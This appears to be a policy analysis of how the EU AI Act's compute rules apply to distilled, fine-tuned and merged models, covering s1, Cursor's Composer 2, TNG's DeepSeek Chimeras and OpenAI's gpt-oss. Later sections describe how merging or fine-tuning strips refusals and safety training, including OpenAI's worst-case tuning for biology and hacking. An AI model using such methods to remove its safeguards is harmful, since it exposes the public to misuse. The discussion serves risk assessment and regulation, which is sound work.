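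The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. It doesn't explain why it leaves out the teacher's training compute, but there are some reasons to do so. One teacher may have thousands of students, and each student's developer would have to count all of the teacher's training compute. Developers who buy answers from a closed model such as Gemini usually don't know how much compute was used to train it. It would also be hard to decide which models count as teachers. DeepSeek reports that the web pages it collected for V3-Base contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so a strict rule might make DeepSeek count some of OpenAI's compute too.

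These are good reasons not to count the teacher's compute. They are also reasons to doubt that compute is the right measure for a student, because most of the computation behind its new skill took place in the teacher, which the rule leaves out.

The exception for public data creates an odd incentive to publish. Muennighoff and colleagues published their data, so they would probably not have to count the compute Gemini used for it even if s1 were a systemic-risk model. If they had kept the data private, they would have had to estimate that compute without knowing how large Gemini is.

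### Whether a student is a modified version of its teacher

The 32-billion-weight student model distilled from R1 started with Qwen's weights and was trained on R1's answers. Distillation did not change R1's weights, so the student is a modified version of Qwen rather than of R1, although its new skill came from R1. New York's repealed clause on distillation, however, tied a student to its teacher.

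The Commission's broad view of a model's lifecycle complicates this, because it includes the provider's own distillation. The student could then count both as a version of R1, which DeepSeek must document, and as a modified Qwen, for which DeepSeek has no duties under the one-third criterion. If an unrelated developer downloaded R1 and made an identical student, it would count only as a modified Qwen.

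The Commission probably didn't mean to go that far, since a student model that starts from another company's weights isn't simply a stage of R1's development. The Commission's view fits better where a company distils its own large model into its own small one.

When a company trains a student model from scratch on a teacher model's answers, there is no base model to compare the student with. If the student is general-purpose and the company places it on the EU market, the company is the provider of a new model.

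### Distillation without permission

Unlicensed distillation means training a student model on a teacher model's outputs without the consent of the teacher's owner. It does not require the teacher's weights. Muennighoff and colleagues, for instance, got all their training answers through Google's API. A company that sells access to a model can forbid customers to train competing models on its answers and close the accounts of those who do.

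The s1 experiment suggests that this is weak protection. A thousand answers were enough, and the 59,029 questions from which they were selected would be easy to miss among the requests to a popular service. Seven days after releasing s1, the team released s1.1, trained on the same 1,000 questions with R1's reasoning in place of Gemini's. On AIME 2025, the score without forcing rose from 26.7% to 50%. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, a review from August 2026, treats s1.1 as the main version. DeepSeek has published R1's weights, so it cannot stop people from using R1 as a teacher by closing their accounts.

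DeepSeek says it did not intentionally include answers generated by OpenAI's models in the last phase of V3-Base's pre-training, but accepts that such answers on web pages may have passed on some knowledge indirectly. Outsiders can't easily check this without the training data.

The owner's consent matters less for public safety than it does commercially, because a student model is equally capable with or without it. Consent would help if the owner used the licence to require safety tests.

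A student may also lack protections used with its teacher. R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of DeepSeek's own set of 1,120 safety questions when it ran alone, and to 8.5% when a separate filter checked the conversation. The filter is part of DeepSeek's online service, so people who download R1 or one of its students have to build their own.

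## Composer 2: a commercial model trained on another company's open weights

Cursor, an American company that sells a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, released Composer 2 in March 2026. The s1 team changed its base model a good deal with less than half an hour of training, but Cursor says it used far more compute to modify its base model than had gone into creating it. The European Commission had written that few modifications may currently meet its one-third criterion, and Composer 2 is probably one that does.

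### How the base model came to light

Cursor's launch announcement did not mention a base model. VentureBeat reports that a developer called Fynn identified one within hours by routing the editor's traffic through a program that recorded it. One request contained the identifier of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. Moonshot then congratulated Cursor in a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) copied to his blog. In it, Moonshot confirmed that K2.5 was the foundation and said that Cursor had access to it through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss".

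The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) gives a fuller account. Cursor considered three open models and chose K2.5 partly because it ran efficiently on Cursor's infrastructure. It first continued K2.5's pre-training on text that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted coding tasks in a close copy of the Cursor editor and earned rewards for correct and concise solutions. Cursor ran the training itself and sent the updated weights to Fireworks, which generated the model's attempts. Cursor therefore held the weights, which avoids the ambiguity of fine-tuning through an API, where the customer never holds them.

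### Three times the base model's compute

Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). If so, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot used for the base, or about nine times the one-third threshold.

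The Decoder reports the quarter as a share of pre-training only. That is less plausible, because Cursor would then have needed tens of trillions of tokens of extra text before it began reinforcement learning. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* makes a similar claim about total compute for the next version, which uses the same Kimi base. It puts additional training and reinforcement learning at 85% of that model's compute.

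Outsiders can't check either figure, because the technical report gives no token count or FLOP total for Cursor's own training. But Robinson's figure could be badly wrong without changing the result, because the compute used for a modification falls to one-third of the base model's only when the base model accounts for three-quarters of the total.

He may also have counted compute that the EU guidelines leave out for ordinary models, such as that used to generate the model's attempts at each task. Cursor would still pass the threshold if just over a ninth of its compute went directly into changing the weights. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating it, so if Cursor trained once on every token the model generated, about three-quarters of its reinforcement-learning compute would count.

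### Whether the total passes 10²⁵ FLOP

The AI Act's systemic-risk threshold applies to the total, so an estimate has to start from the base. K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. Moonshot's Kimi Team, in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), lists 15 trillion tokens of joint training on text and images, followed by 0.7 trillion tokens of longer documents and videos:

6 × 32 billion active weights × 15.7 trillion tokens ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

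It is unclear whether to count the training of K2, Moonshot's earlier text-only model, which used a separate 15 trillion tokens. The Kimi Team describes K2 as the foundation of K2.5, which suggests that the joint training continued from K2. But it also says that it mixed text and images at a constant ratio "throughout the entire training process", which sounds more like training from scratch. If K2's tokens count as well, the base model took about 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

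| | Joint training only | K2's training as well |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 5.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Cursor's training for Composer 2 | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Composer 2, total | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Composer 2.5, total | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |

Composer 2 therefore probably exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, though only slightly on the lower estimate. If "about a quarter" meant 31%, the lower total would fall just under the threshold. But both estimates leave out Moonshot's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and including that compute would raise them. Composer 2.5 comfortably exceeds the threshold on both estimates. K2.5 alone falls short on both, so the Act does not presume that it is a systemic-risk model.

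All these totals are far below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the California and New York laws, which therefore don't cover either version of Composer. They may cover Cursor's next model. Cursor says it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute. If that means ten times Composer 2.5's compute, the new model will take between 2 × 10²⁶ and 4 × 10²⁶ operations.

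### What Cursor owes in the EU

Cursor could first argue that Composer 2 is not a general-purpose model. Sanger told Bloomberg that Cursor had trained it only on code and that it would be unable to write poems. The guidelines' exception for narrow models, such as those that only play chess or transcribe speech, might then apply.

The argument is weak. Moonshot had already trained the base model on trillions of tokens of general text, and extra training on code is unlikely to have removed everything the model learned from it. Composer 2 also searches the web, answers questions and writes plans. If the argument succeeded, Cursor would have no duties as the provider of a general-purpose model.

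Assuming it fails, Cursor is the provider of a new general-purpose model under the one-third criterion. This applies even if Cursor doesn't publish the weights, because a company places its own model on the market when it sells a product containing it. Cursor then has the documentation and copyright duties of an ordinary modifier.

If total training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, Cursor also takes on the duties of a systemic-risk provider. Cursor already counts as the provider, so this avoids the problem of a small modification pushing a model over the threshold with nobody clearly responsible.

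Cursor could try to rebut the presumption by showing that Composer 2 does not match the most advanced models. This argument is weakened by Cursor's own report, in which it described Composer 2 as "a frontier-level coding model". But the argument becomes easier to make as competing models improve. By the time Cursor released Composer 2.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a command line, compared with 61.7% for Composer 2.

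Under the guidelines, Cursor's later changes are part of the same model. Cursor says it trains Composer on real users' interactions and releases an improved version several times a day. It would have to keep its documentation and compute total up to date, and anyone testing the model would have to specify which version they tested.

### The open-source exemption and the Kimi licence

Moonshot is the provider of K2.5, but the AI Act exempts providers of open models from some duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. An exempt provider does not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities, supply information to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, because an open licence reveals little about either.

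The European Commission sets three conditions:

1. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. It may require credit or the same terms for derivatives, and may include proportionate safety restrictions. Limits to non-commercial use, separate commercial licences and restrictions that start at a certain number of users all disqualify it.
2. The provider must not charge for the model. Charging only for commercial or large-scale use counts as payment, as does offering the model solely on the provider's own paid platform, or collecting users' personal data for anything but security. Optional paid support is allowed.
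3. The weights must be public, along with information on the architecture and on how to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations.

Moonshot has published the weights and a detailed technical report, so the doubt is about the licence, which is the permissive MIT licence with an added condition. A Hacker News thread quotes the condition, which requires a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to "prominently display 'Kimi K2.5'" in its interface.

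The condition applies only above a certain scale, like the restrictions that the Commission rejects. But a company above the threshold can still use the model for anything, without asking or paying, as long as it gives credit, which the guidelines allow. The Kimi licence therefore probably qualifies, although it requires a label on the screen, which is more than the usual line in a file of notices. Open-source specialists were divided on a similar question. When the same clause appeared with K2, Maffulli (2025) told the Open Source Initiative's mailing list, in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, that some people thought it incompatible with the accepted definition of open source. In the same discussion, Duan (2025) asked whether the clause would cover a company that used Kimi only to clean its training data.

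Moonshot's next licence, for Kimi K3, almost certainly fails the test. According to Willison (2026), the licence requires companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use if they and their affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months.

Cursor very likely passes the revenue threshold in the K2.5 licence. It has around 50,000 business customers, so an average of $400 a month from each would be enough. But passing the threshold doesn't prove a breach, because the partnership through Fireworks may have had its own terms. If Moonshot had waived the naming condition for Cursor for a fee, that would look a little like charging for large-scale use, which could endanger Moonshot's exemption.

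The naming condition covers derivative works, so it extends to Cursor. The EU exemption is only for providers whose own models are open, and Cursor doesn't qualify because it keeps Composer's weights private and charges for its use. The guidelines expressly allow someone who modifies an open model to release the result on closed terms, so Cursor's choice doesn't affect Moonshot's exemption.

Part of a model can go undocumented, because the original provider is exempt and an ordinary modifier has to document only its own changes. In this case both companies published technical reports anyway. Cursor would also have to assess the whole of Composer 2 under the systemic-risk duties if the model's compute total is as high as it appears.

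### Two providers outside the EU

The AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Cursor must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on that market. Moonshot must do the same unless the open-source exemption applies, in which case the Commission has to deal directly with Moonshot in China.

Moonshot might also argue that it has more time. Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this deadline to a model's whole lifecycle. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025. If K2.5 is a later stage of K2, it could share that deadline, but if Moonshot began a new large pre-training run, K2.5 is a new model and the duties applied at once. Whether K2.5 is a new model therefore decides whether K2's compute counts, and may also decide the deadline. Cursor cannot use this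 argument because it is a different company and released Composer 2 in 2026.

Under the guidelines, if a developer supplies a model only outside the EU and a customer builds it into a product and sells it in the EU, the developer is still the model's provider unless it has clearly excluded the EU market. If it has, the customer becomes the provider of the base model too. Moonshot put K2.5 on a public hub for anyone to download, so it can hardly claim to have excluded the EU market.

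Businesses that use Cursor have almost no obligations under these rules, because they don't alter the weights and using the tool to write code doesn't count as building an AI system. Since they aren't building an AI system, they also have no right to the documentation that model providers must give to companies that are. This would change if, for example, a firm used the assistant to rate its programmers' performance, since that could make it the provider of a high-risk system.

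### Composer 2 against its base

Composer 2 would probably also meet a capability trigger based on gain over the base model, but that depends on the test. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* compares Composer 2 with its base model, K2.5, on three tests, including CursorBench, which uses tasks from Cursor's own engineers, and SWE-bench Multilingual, which uses bugs from public software projects. Cursor ran K2.5 in its own harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, and also reported Moonshot's published scores where they existed.

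| Test | K2.5, run by Cursor | K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | none | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

A trigger set at a ten-point gain would apply on the first two tests but not on the third, where Composer 2 gains 8.6 points over Cursor's run of K2.5 and only 0.7 over Moonshot's own score. The choice of harness changes K2.5's score on that test by almost as much as Cursor's training seems to have improved it.

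CursorBench shows the largest gain but is the least neutral test. Cursor wrote it, keeps it private and trained Composer 2 in the same harness, which was new to K2.5. Synopticon Research cites an outside test on the web framework Next.js, in which K2.5 scored 19% and Composer 2 scored 76%. That supports a large gain, though the site is a secondary source and seems to have misread the compute figure, since it says Cursor used four times the base model's compute instead of three.

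Cursor's results give some evidence that the training did more than bring out what K2.5 could already do. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model give its best answer more often. If so, its average score should rise while its best score over several attempts stays flat. In Cursor's run, both rose. However, Cursor measured these scores from the start of reinforcement learning, after it had trained the model further on code, and it reports no results outside coding.

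Cursor ignored tests of coding agents when it chose a base model, because reinforcement learning can change those scores drastically. A regulator who had run such tests on K2.5 in February would have learned little about how well Composer 2 would do on them in March.

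## The DeepSeek Chimera models: merging without new training

Cursor passed the one-third threshold by a wide margin because it trained its base model at length. In 2025 the German software consultancy TNG Technology Consulting released new models that it had made without any training, by combining the weights of models DeepSeek had published. One of them scored higher than two of its three parent models on several tests.

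### From averaging to choosing parts

A merge that averages two models' weights can also favour one of them. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two models, the merged model is

θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the first model's share. Averaging can dilute what each model learned. Suppose a weight is 0.40 in the base, 0.50 in a version fine-tuned on maths and 0.38 in a version fine-tuned on law. The average is 0.44, so the merged model keeps less than half of the change that the maths training made.

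Newer methods combine the changes made by fine-tuning instead, as Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*. Task arithmetic subtracts the base from each fine-tuned model, which here gives +0.10 for maths and −0.02 for law, and adds the changes back to the base. At full strength, the weight becomes 0.48. TIES, a refinement, discards the smallest changes, finds the dominant direction of the rest for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. Here it would ignore the −0.02 and set the weight to 0.50. Another method, DARE, drops many of the changes at random and scales up the rest. Hobbyists can use all of these methods through a free program called mergekit.

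TNG's method, Assembly of Experts, can also choose whole parts from each parent. It suits DeepSeek's V3 models because of how they divide their 671 billion weights. Most layers contain 256 blocks of weights called "routed experts", as well as shared experts that process every token. In each of these layers, the model uses only eight routed experts per token. The weights are stored in 91,991 tables, and TNG can copy each table from one parent or blend several parents' versions.

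### How TNG built the Chimeras

*Assembly of Experts* (Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues, 2025) describes TNG's experiments blending two parent models in many proportions. V3-0324, DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3, answers briefly, while R1 reasons at length first. TNG found no broken models among the blends. Reasoning scores rose smoothly with R1's share, but use of the marker with which R1 ends its reasoning changed abruptly. Blends with at least 50.4% of R1 usually wrote the marker, and those with less generally did not.

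The team then merged only the tables that differed most between the parents. Scores held up until the merge began to leave out R1's routed experts, which suggested that much of R1's reasoning ability was in those experts. TNG therefore built the first Chimera, R1T, with all the routed experts from R1 and everything else from V3-0324, and released it in April 2025. According to TNG Technology Consulting's *New research paper on the "Assembly of Experts" for TNG's Chimera model* (2025), the merge took less than an hour of CPU time.

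Klagges and colleagues report that R1T came close to R1 on the average of AIME 2024 and MT-Bench, a test of conversation, while writing about 40% fewer tokens. This choice of benchmarks somewhat favored R1T, which fell further behind R1 when TNG later replaced MT-Bench with AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond.

The second model, R1T2, followed in July and added a third parent, R1-0528, DeepSeek's May update of R1. TNG Technology Consulting's *Release of DeepSeek-TNG R1T2 Chimera* (2025) describes it as about 20% faster than R1 and more than twice as fast as R1-0528. It is faster because its answers are shorter, with about 40% as many tokens as R1-0528's, according to VentureBeat. The scores below, in percent, come from Hugging Face's *DeepSeek TNG R1T2 Chimera*, a user's copy of TNG's model card.

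| Test | V3-0324 | R1 | R1-0528 | R1T | R1T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.4 | 79.8 | 91.4 | 74.7 | 82.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 49.6 | 70.0 | 87.5 | 58.3 | 70.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.4 | 71.5 | 81.0 | 72.0 | 77.9 |
| Aider Polyglot (coding) | 44.9 | 52.0 | 71.6 | 48.4 | 64.4 |

VentureBeat repeats TNG's claim that R1T2 reaches 90% to 92% of R1-0528's performance on the first three tests. The table's figures give 80% on AIME 2025, 96% on GPQA and an average of 89% across the three. TNG measured its own models but took most of the parents' scores from published results, so small differences mean little. R1T2's lead over R1 on AIME 2024 is less than one problem. Its leads on GPQA and Aider are more convincing.

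### How much compute a merged model contains

When someone creates a model by merging or averaging weights, the European Commission requires the estimate of the new model's cumulative compute to include the compute used to train the weights that were combined. The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic-risk models applies to this total.

R1T2's three parents all descend from the same pre-training run. DeepSeek made R1 from V3-Base, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes R1-0528 as built on V3-Base too. Klagges and colleagues treat V3-0324 as another fine-tuned version of V3. By the usual formula, V3-Base took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A developer adding up R1T2's training compute could count that figure once, or three times because it is part of each parent's total.

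The estimate also depends on the method. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) puts V3's training at 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips. If the H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 and ran at 50% utilisation, as in the Commission's worked examples, the training used about 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| | Estimate from tokens | Estimate from chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Shared base counted once | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 5.0 × 10²⁴ |
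| Shared base counted for each of three parents | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |

If the pre-training compute is counted three times, the total is only about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP below the 10²⁵ threshold under one permitted method and well above it under the other. The parents' own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would probably close that gap. If the pre-training is counted once, the total would pass the threshold only if that later training had used more compute than the pre-training did.

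The wording of the rule supports counting the base model's training compute three times, because the Commission makes no deduction for shared ancestry and an estimate for each parent on its own would include the whole base. It also supports counting that compute once, because DeepSeek did the computation only once.

Counting the shared pre-training run once is the better reading. Averaging a model with an exact copy of itself leaves it unchanged, yet separate counting would double its compute. Under separate counting, averaging four lightly tuned copies of V3-Base would also produce a presumed systemic-risk model with little new computation. The guidelines treat a provider's own merges as part of one model's lifecycle, which starts with a single pre-training run. If DeepSeek had made R1T2 itself, it would have counted that run once, and the count shouldn't triple because another company did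 the merge.

Counting the parents separately makes sense when they had separate pre-training runs, as they can in a merge that stacks layers from unrelated models. The Commission could settle the matter by telling developers to count each training run once.

The question of how to count discarded parts would remain. R1T contains R1's routed experts but not R1's other weights, so a developer might want to count only part of R1's compute. There is no good way to divide that compute, because training adjusts the parts together. The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data even when the samples are discarded, which suggests counting all of R1's compute.

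### The one-third rule and TNG's duties

The one-third rule gives yet another answer. It is based on the compute used for the modification, and by that measure TNG is not a provider. Blending three parents takes about five operations per weight (three multiplications and two additions). For 671 billion weights, that is 3.4 × 10¹² FLOP, or about a trillionth of the compute used to train V3-Base. Copying R1's experts into V3-0324 took even less arithmetic.

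The tiny figure is the better reading, because for a model without systemic risk the European Commission counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. It states its rule on merged weights only for cumulative compute. A regulator could object that TNG modified V3-0324 by adding R1's weights, which would make R1's training part of the modification. The share would then be at least 100%, since R1's total includes the training of the base model it shares with V3-0324.

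If the base model's compute counts three times, R1T2 could be presumed to be a systemic-risk model. No provider would be responsible for it, because TNG used almost no compute and each of DeepSeek's models is below the threshold.

TNG might still be a provider under the general test of significant change, since R1T2 differs considerably from at least one of its parents. Its duties would depend almost entirely on how many times the base model's training compute is counted. TNG would have almost nothing to do as an ordinary provider, because it released R1T2 under the MIT licence and used no training data of its own. If it were a systemic-risk provider, it would lose the open-source exemption and take on all the heavier duties.

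Even if TNG counted as a provider, it would have until August 2027 to comply for R1T and R1T2, because it released them before the duties began to apply. TNG released a later model, TNG-R1T-Chimera, in November 2025, according to TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Research*. It could claim the same deadline for that model only by arguing that it is a later stage of an earlier one, which is hard for a firm that has never done a large pre-training run.

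About two weeks before the Commission published its guidelines, TNG Technology Consulting responded to the Act by advising R1T2's users in the EU to check their compliance or stop using the model after 1 August 2025. The advice was mostly aimed at the wrong people, since the duties on general-purpose models fall on providers. Demand doesn't seem to have suffered, at least worldwide. TNG reports that the Chimera family processed more than 10 billion tokens on 8 October 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

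### Whether a merge can outdo all its parents

R1T2 scores below R1-0528 on every test in the table. If a merged model's capabilities always fell between those of its parents, merging public models would add little danger, because anyone could already download the strongest parent.

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, set out to make merged models that outperform every parent model. Akiba and colleagues thought that people relied too much on intuition when choosing merging recipes, so they had a program search for better ones. The program builds a merged model from each recipe, scores it on test questions and varies the best recipes to make new ones. Some recipes blend the weights of each layer in different proportions. Others leave the weights unchanged and pass the text through layers taken from different models.

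For two models with 32 layers each and a path of 60 steps, the second kind has 65⁶⁰ possibilities, or about 10¹⁰⁹. The team made the search manageable by fixing the order of the layers and letting the program decide only which to include.

Sakana used this method to combine Japanese with mathematical reasoning, and scored the candidates on school word problems in Japanese. The merged model, with 7 billion weights, beat some earlier Japanese models with 70 billion on standard Japanese tests that nobody had trained it for. This is good evidence that merging can combine skills from different models, but weaker evidence that the merged model beat its own parents, because the comparison was with other, larger models. Klagges and colleagues also cite work in which other researchers used TIES to merge a DeepSeek maths model with a DeepSeek coding model, and the result outperformed both on reasoning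 tests.

The Commission excludes purely diagnostic testing from a model's total compute, but Sakana's program used the test scores to choose the weights, so the compute used in its search probably counts. If a developer tries 1,000 recipes for a model with 7 billion weights, and each candidate writes 300 tokens on each of 1,000 questions, the search takes 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at two operations per weight per token. That is about 1/8,000 of the Commission's fallback threshold for ordinary models.

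### What happens to the parents' safety training

Merging can weaken a model's refusals because it changes the weights they depend on. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes blending two chat models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with their base versions in varying proportions. As the base's share grew, safety scores on a toxic-text test fell to about the base's level, between 43% and 60%. Scores on a hazardous-knowledge test hardly moved, with Qwen's staying between 60% and 62%. The paper concludes that such a merge is always at least as safe as the base, which is already public.

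The flat scores support that conclusion as far as knowledge goes, but the two tests don't measure how well a model follows instructions or how often it refuses. A base model with no chat training follows instructions poorly. A blend might follow them well and refuse very little, which would make it more useful to a criminal than either parent.

Other merged models can be too permissive or too cautious. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes ordinary merges that begin with a refusal and then give part of a harmful procedure anyway, and others that refuse to discuss basic medical triage.

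Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (*Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, 2026) tested whether two kinds of safety training both survive merging. They fine-tuned one copy of a small Gemma model to grade how harmful a medical request is on a four-level scale, and another to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. The first graded 77% of requests correctly and the second refused 88% of jailbreaks. The team then merged the two models in equal shares, using four methods. The merged models refused 81% to 85% of jailbreaks but graded at most 12.9% of requests correctly, worse than guessing.

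The team thinks the refusal training outweighed the grading because it had changed the weights four to five times as much. The refusal model had also trained on far more examples, about 262,000 against 9,000. When the team cut the refusal data to match, three merging methods still lost the grading. The fourth, which combines DARE and TIES, recovered 20% accuracy but refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks. The test covered one pair of very small models, so the numbers may not carry over to a model like R1T2. But it shows that a merged model can pass a refusal test even though it has lost another safeguard.

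Merging methods that keep conflicting changes apart may make merged models safer. *LED-Merging* (2025) reports far fewer harmful answers with this approach, but warns that real products would need further protection against attackers who adapt. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends checking safety at several levels of capability, because a merged model may be safe at one level and not at another.

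There is little evidence about the Chimeras themselves. TNG's model card on Hugging Face cites measurements by SpeechMap.ai in which R1T2 was much more reserved than R1T, but less so than R1-0528. The card gives no results for requests about weapons or hacking. For risks, it refers users to Microsoft's guidelines for a different model based on DeepSeek's.

### Which parent is the baseline, and who answers for the result

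A capability trigger based on gain needs a baseline, and R1T2 has three parents that could serve as one. It gains more than ten points over V3-0324 on three of the four tests in the table. Over R1, it gains that much only on Aider, and it scores lower than R1-0528 on all four. A regulator could therefore decide whether a ten-point trigger applies by choosing the parent. Measuring the distance between the models' weights wouldn't identify the right baseline, since a blend lies between its parents.

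The strongest parent is the fairest baseline for ability, because people who want that ability can already download that model. But comparing one test at a time would miss some dangerous merges. Suppose someone merges Birch, which solves 70 of the 100 hacking exercises and refuses 97 of 100 criminal requests, with Cedar, which solves 40 and refuses 3. The merged model solves 65 and refuses 10. It is less capable than Birch and refuses more than Cedar, so it is not more dangerous than both parents on either test.

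The merged model is nevertheless the most dangerous of the three. If the testers presented the exercises as openly criminal requests, Birch would complete about 2, Cedar about 39 and the merged model about 58. Testers need a task that requires both parents' contributions at once, just as Sakana needed maths problems in Japanese rather than separate maths and Japanese tests.

DeepSeek published all three of the Chimeras' parent models, so their original provider is clear. The merge of Birch and Cedar involves the company behind Alder, the makers of Birch and Cedar, and whoever merged them. The European Commission compares a modification with "the original model", in the singular, and has no rule for a merge of several providers' models. Its closest example is a model that different organisations develop for a consortium, in which case the coordinator is usually the provider. That example fits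 this merge poorly because the makers of Birch and Cedar never agreed to work together and may not know about the merge.

Providers of the parent models can't test every combination in advance. The 146 known derivatives of IBM's Granite 3.1 could in principle form 10,585 pairs, not counting different mixing proportions. The Commission's argument from foreseeability therefore applies to many merges at least as well as to large modifications, but the compute criterion will almost never cover them.

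The person who makes a merge chooses the parent models and has the chance to test the result before publishing it, so they are the obvious person to hold responsible. Birch's maker still shares some responsibility for publishing a hacking skill in a form that anyone could separate from the model's refusals. In practice, the person who made the merge may be anonymous, with only a laptop and no means of running the tests.

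## gpt-oss: a developer tests the most dangerous version others could make

The company that trained a model can often run thorough safety tests that someone merging models on a laptop can't. Before OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025, it made dangerous versions of the larger one to see how capable other people could make it in biology and hacking.

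OpenAI's test resembles the company behind Alder training its own Birch and Cedar in private before deciding whether to publish Alder. The original developer applies a capability trigger to a derivative that doesn't exist yet. Nobody has to find the modifiers or test their models one by one, and the developer gets the result while it can still keep the weights private. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company cannot add protections or revoke access once the weights are out.

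### The imagined attacker

Developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all at OpenAI, object that this tests only the released version, which an attacker can change. They therefore imagined an attacker with machine-learning skills, good training software, relevant data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could train gpt-oss much further but could not build an equally good model from scratch.

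OpenAI simulated an attacker by fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b with the reinforcement-learning system it uses for its own reasoning models. One version refused almost no unsafe requests and kept the model's general abilities. OpenAI also trained a version for biology, with specialist data and a web browser, and another for hacking, on 264 exercises from security competitions. It kept the weights of all these versions private.

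The Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, tracks a third area, the ability of AI to improve AI. The team did no special training in this area because gpt-oss was not close to the threshold and they thought a little more training was unlikely to change that.

### Results in biology

On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the tuned version beat the experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and to the browser, so comparing the two scores would greatly exaggerate how much the model had learned, as it would for Cedar.

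The table compares the tuned model's scores with human scores. The human score for the long questions comes from Wallace and colleagues, and the others come from OpenAI's model card.

| Test | Human score | Tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | about 20% (experts) | above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | above |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th-percentile expert) | above |
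| The same test | 80% (experts' most common answers) | below |
| ProtocolQA, errors in published lab procedures | 42% (median expert) | below |
| TroubleshootingBench, errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | below |

OpenAI also compared the tuned model with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its danger threshold. Wallace and colleagues report that the tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on the multiple-choice test of laboratory knowledge and lower on their other three biology tests. In the model card, o3 scores higher on the multiple-choice test too. The paper's results come from a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card's from the released one, which may explain the difference.

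SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a browser.

### Results in hacking

In hacking, OpenAI tried to make a Birch and got something close to Alder. On professional-level competition exercises, which the team had kept out of the training data, the tuned model scored slightly higher than the original, but within the margin of error, and three points below o3. No model completed an attack unaided on any of five simulated computer networks. (The paper implies that some succeeded when the testers gave them hints, while the model card reports that none did.)

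There were fewer ways to improve the model through training at hacking than at biology. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tests, and browsing rarely helped. Most of its failures came from general problems, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon, and OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work alone with tools. Other methods of raising its scores added at most four points.

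Repeated attempts might help an attacker more. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would solve 75% of the professional exercises with 367 attempts at each. They think so many attempts might be practical for a well-funded group searching public code for weaknesses, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

### A threshold that outsiders could not see

OpenAI asked whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss to "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework. A model is High if it would "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

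No test measures this directly, so someone has to judge which scores count as High. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the method before the release and asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process. It later told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

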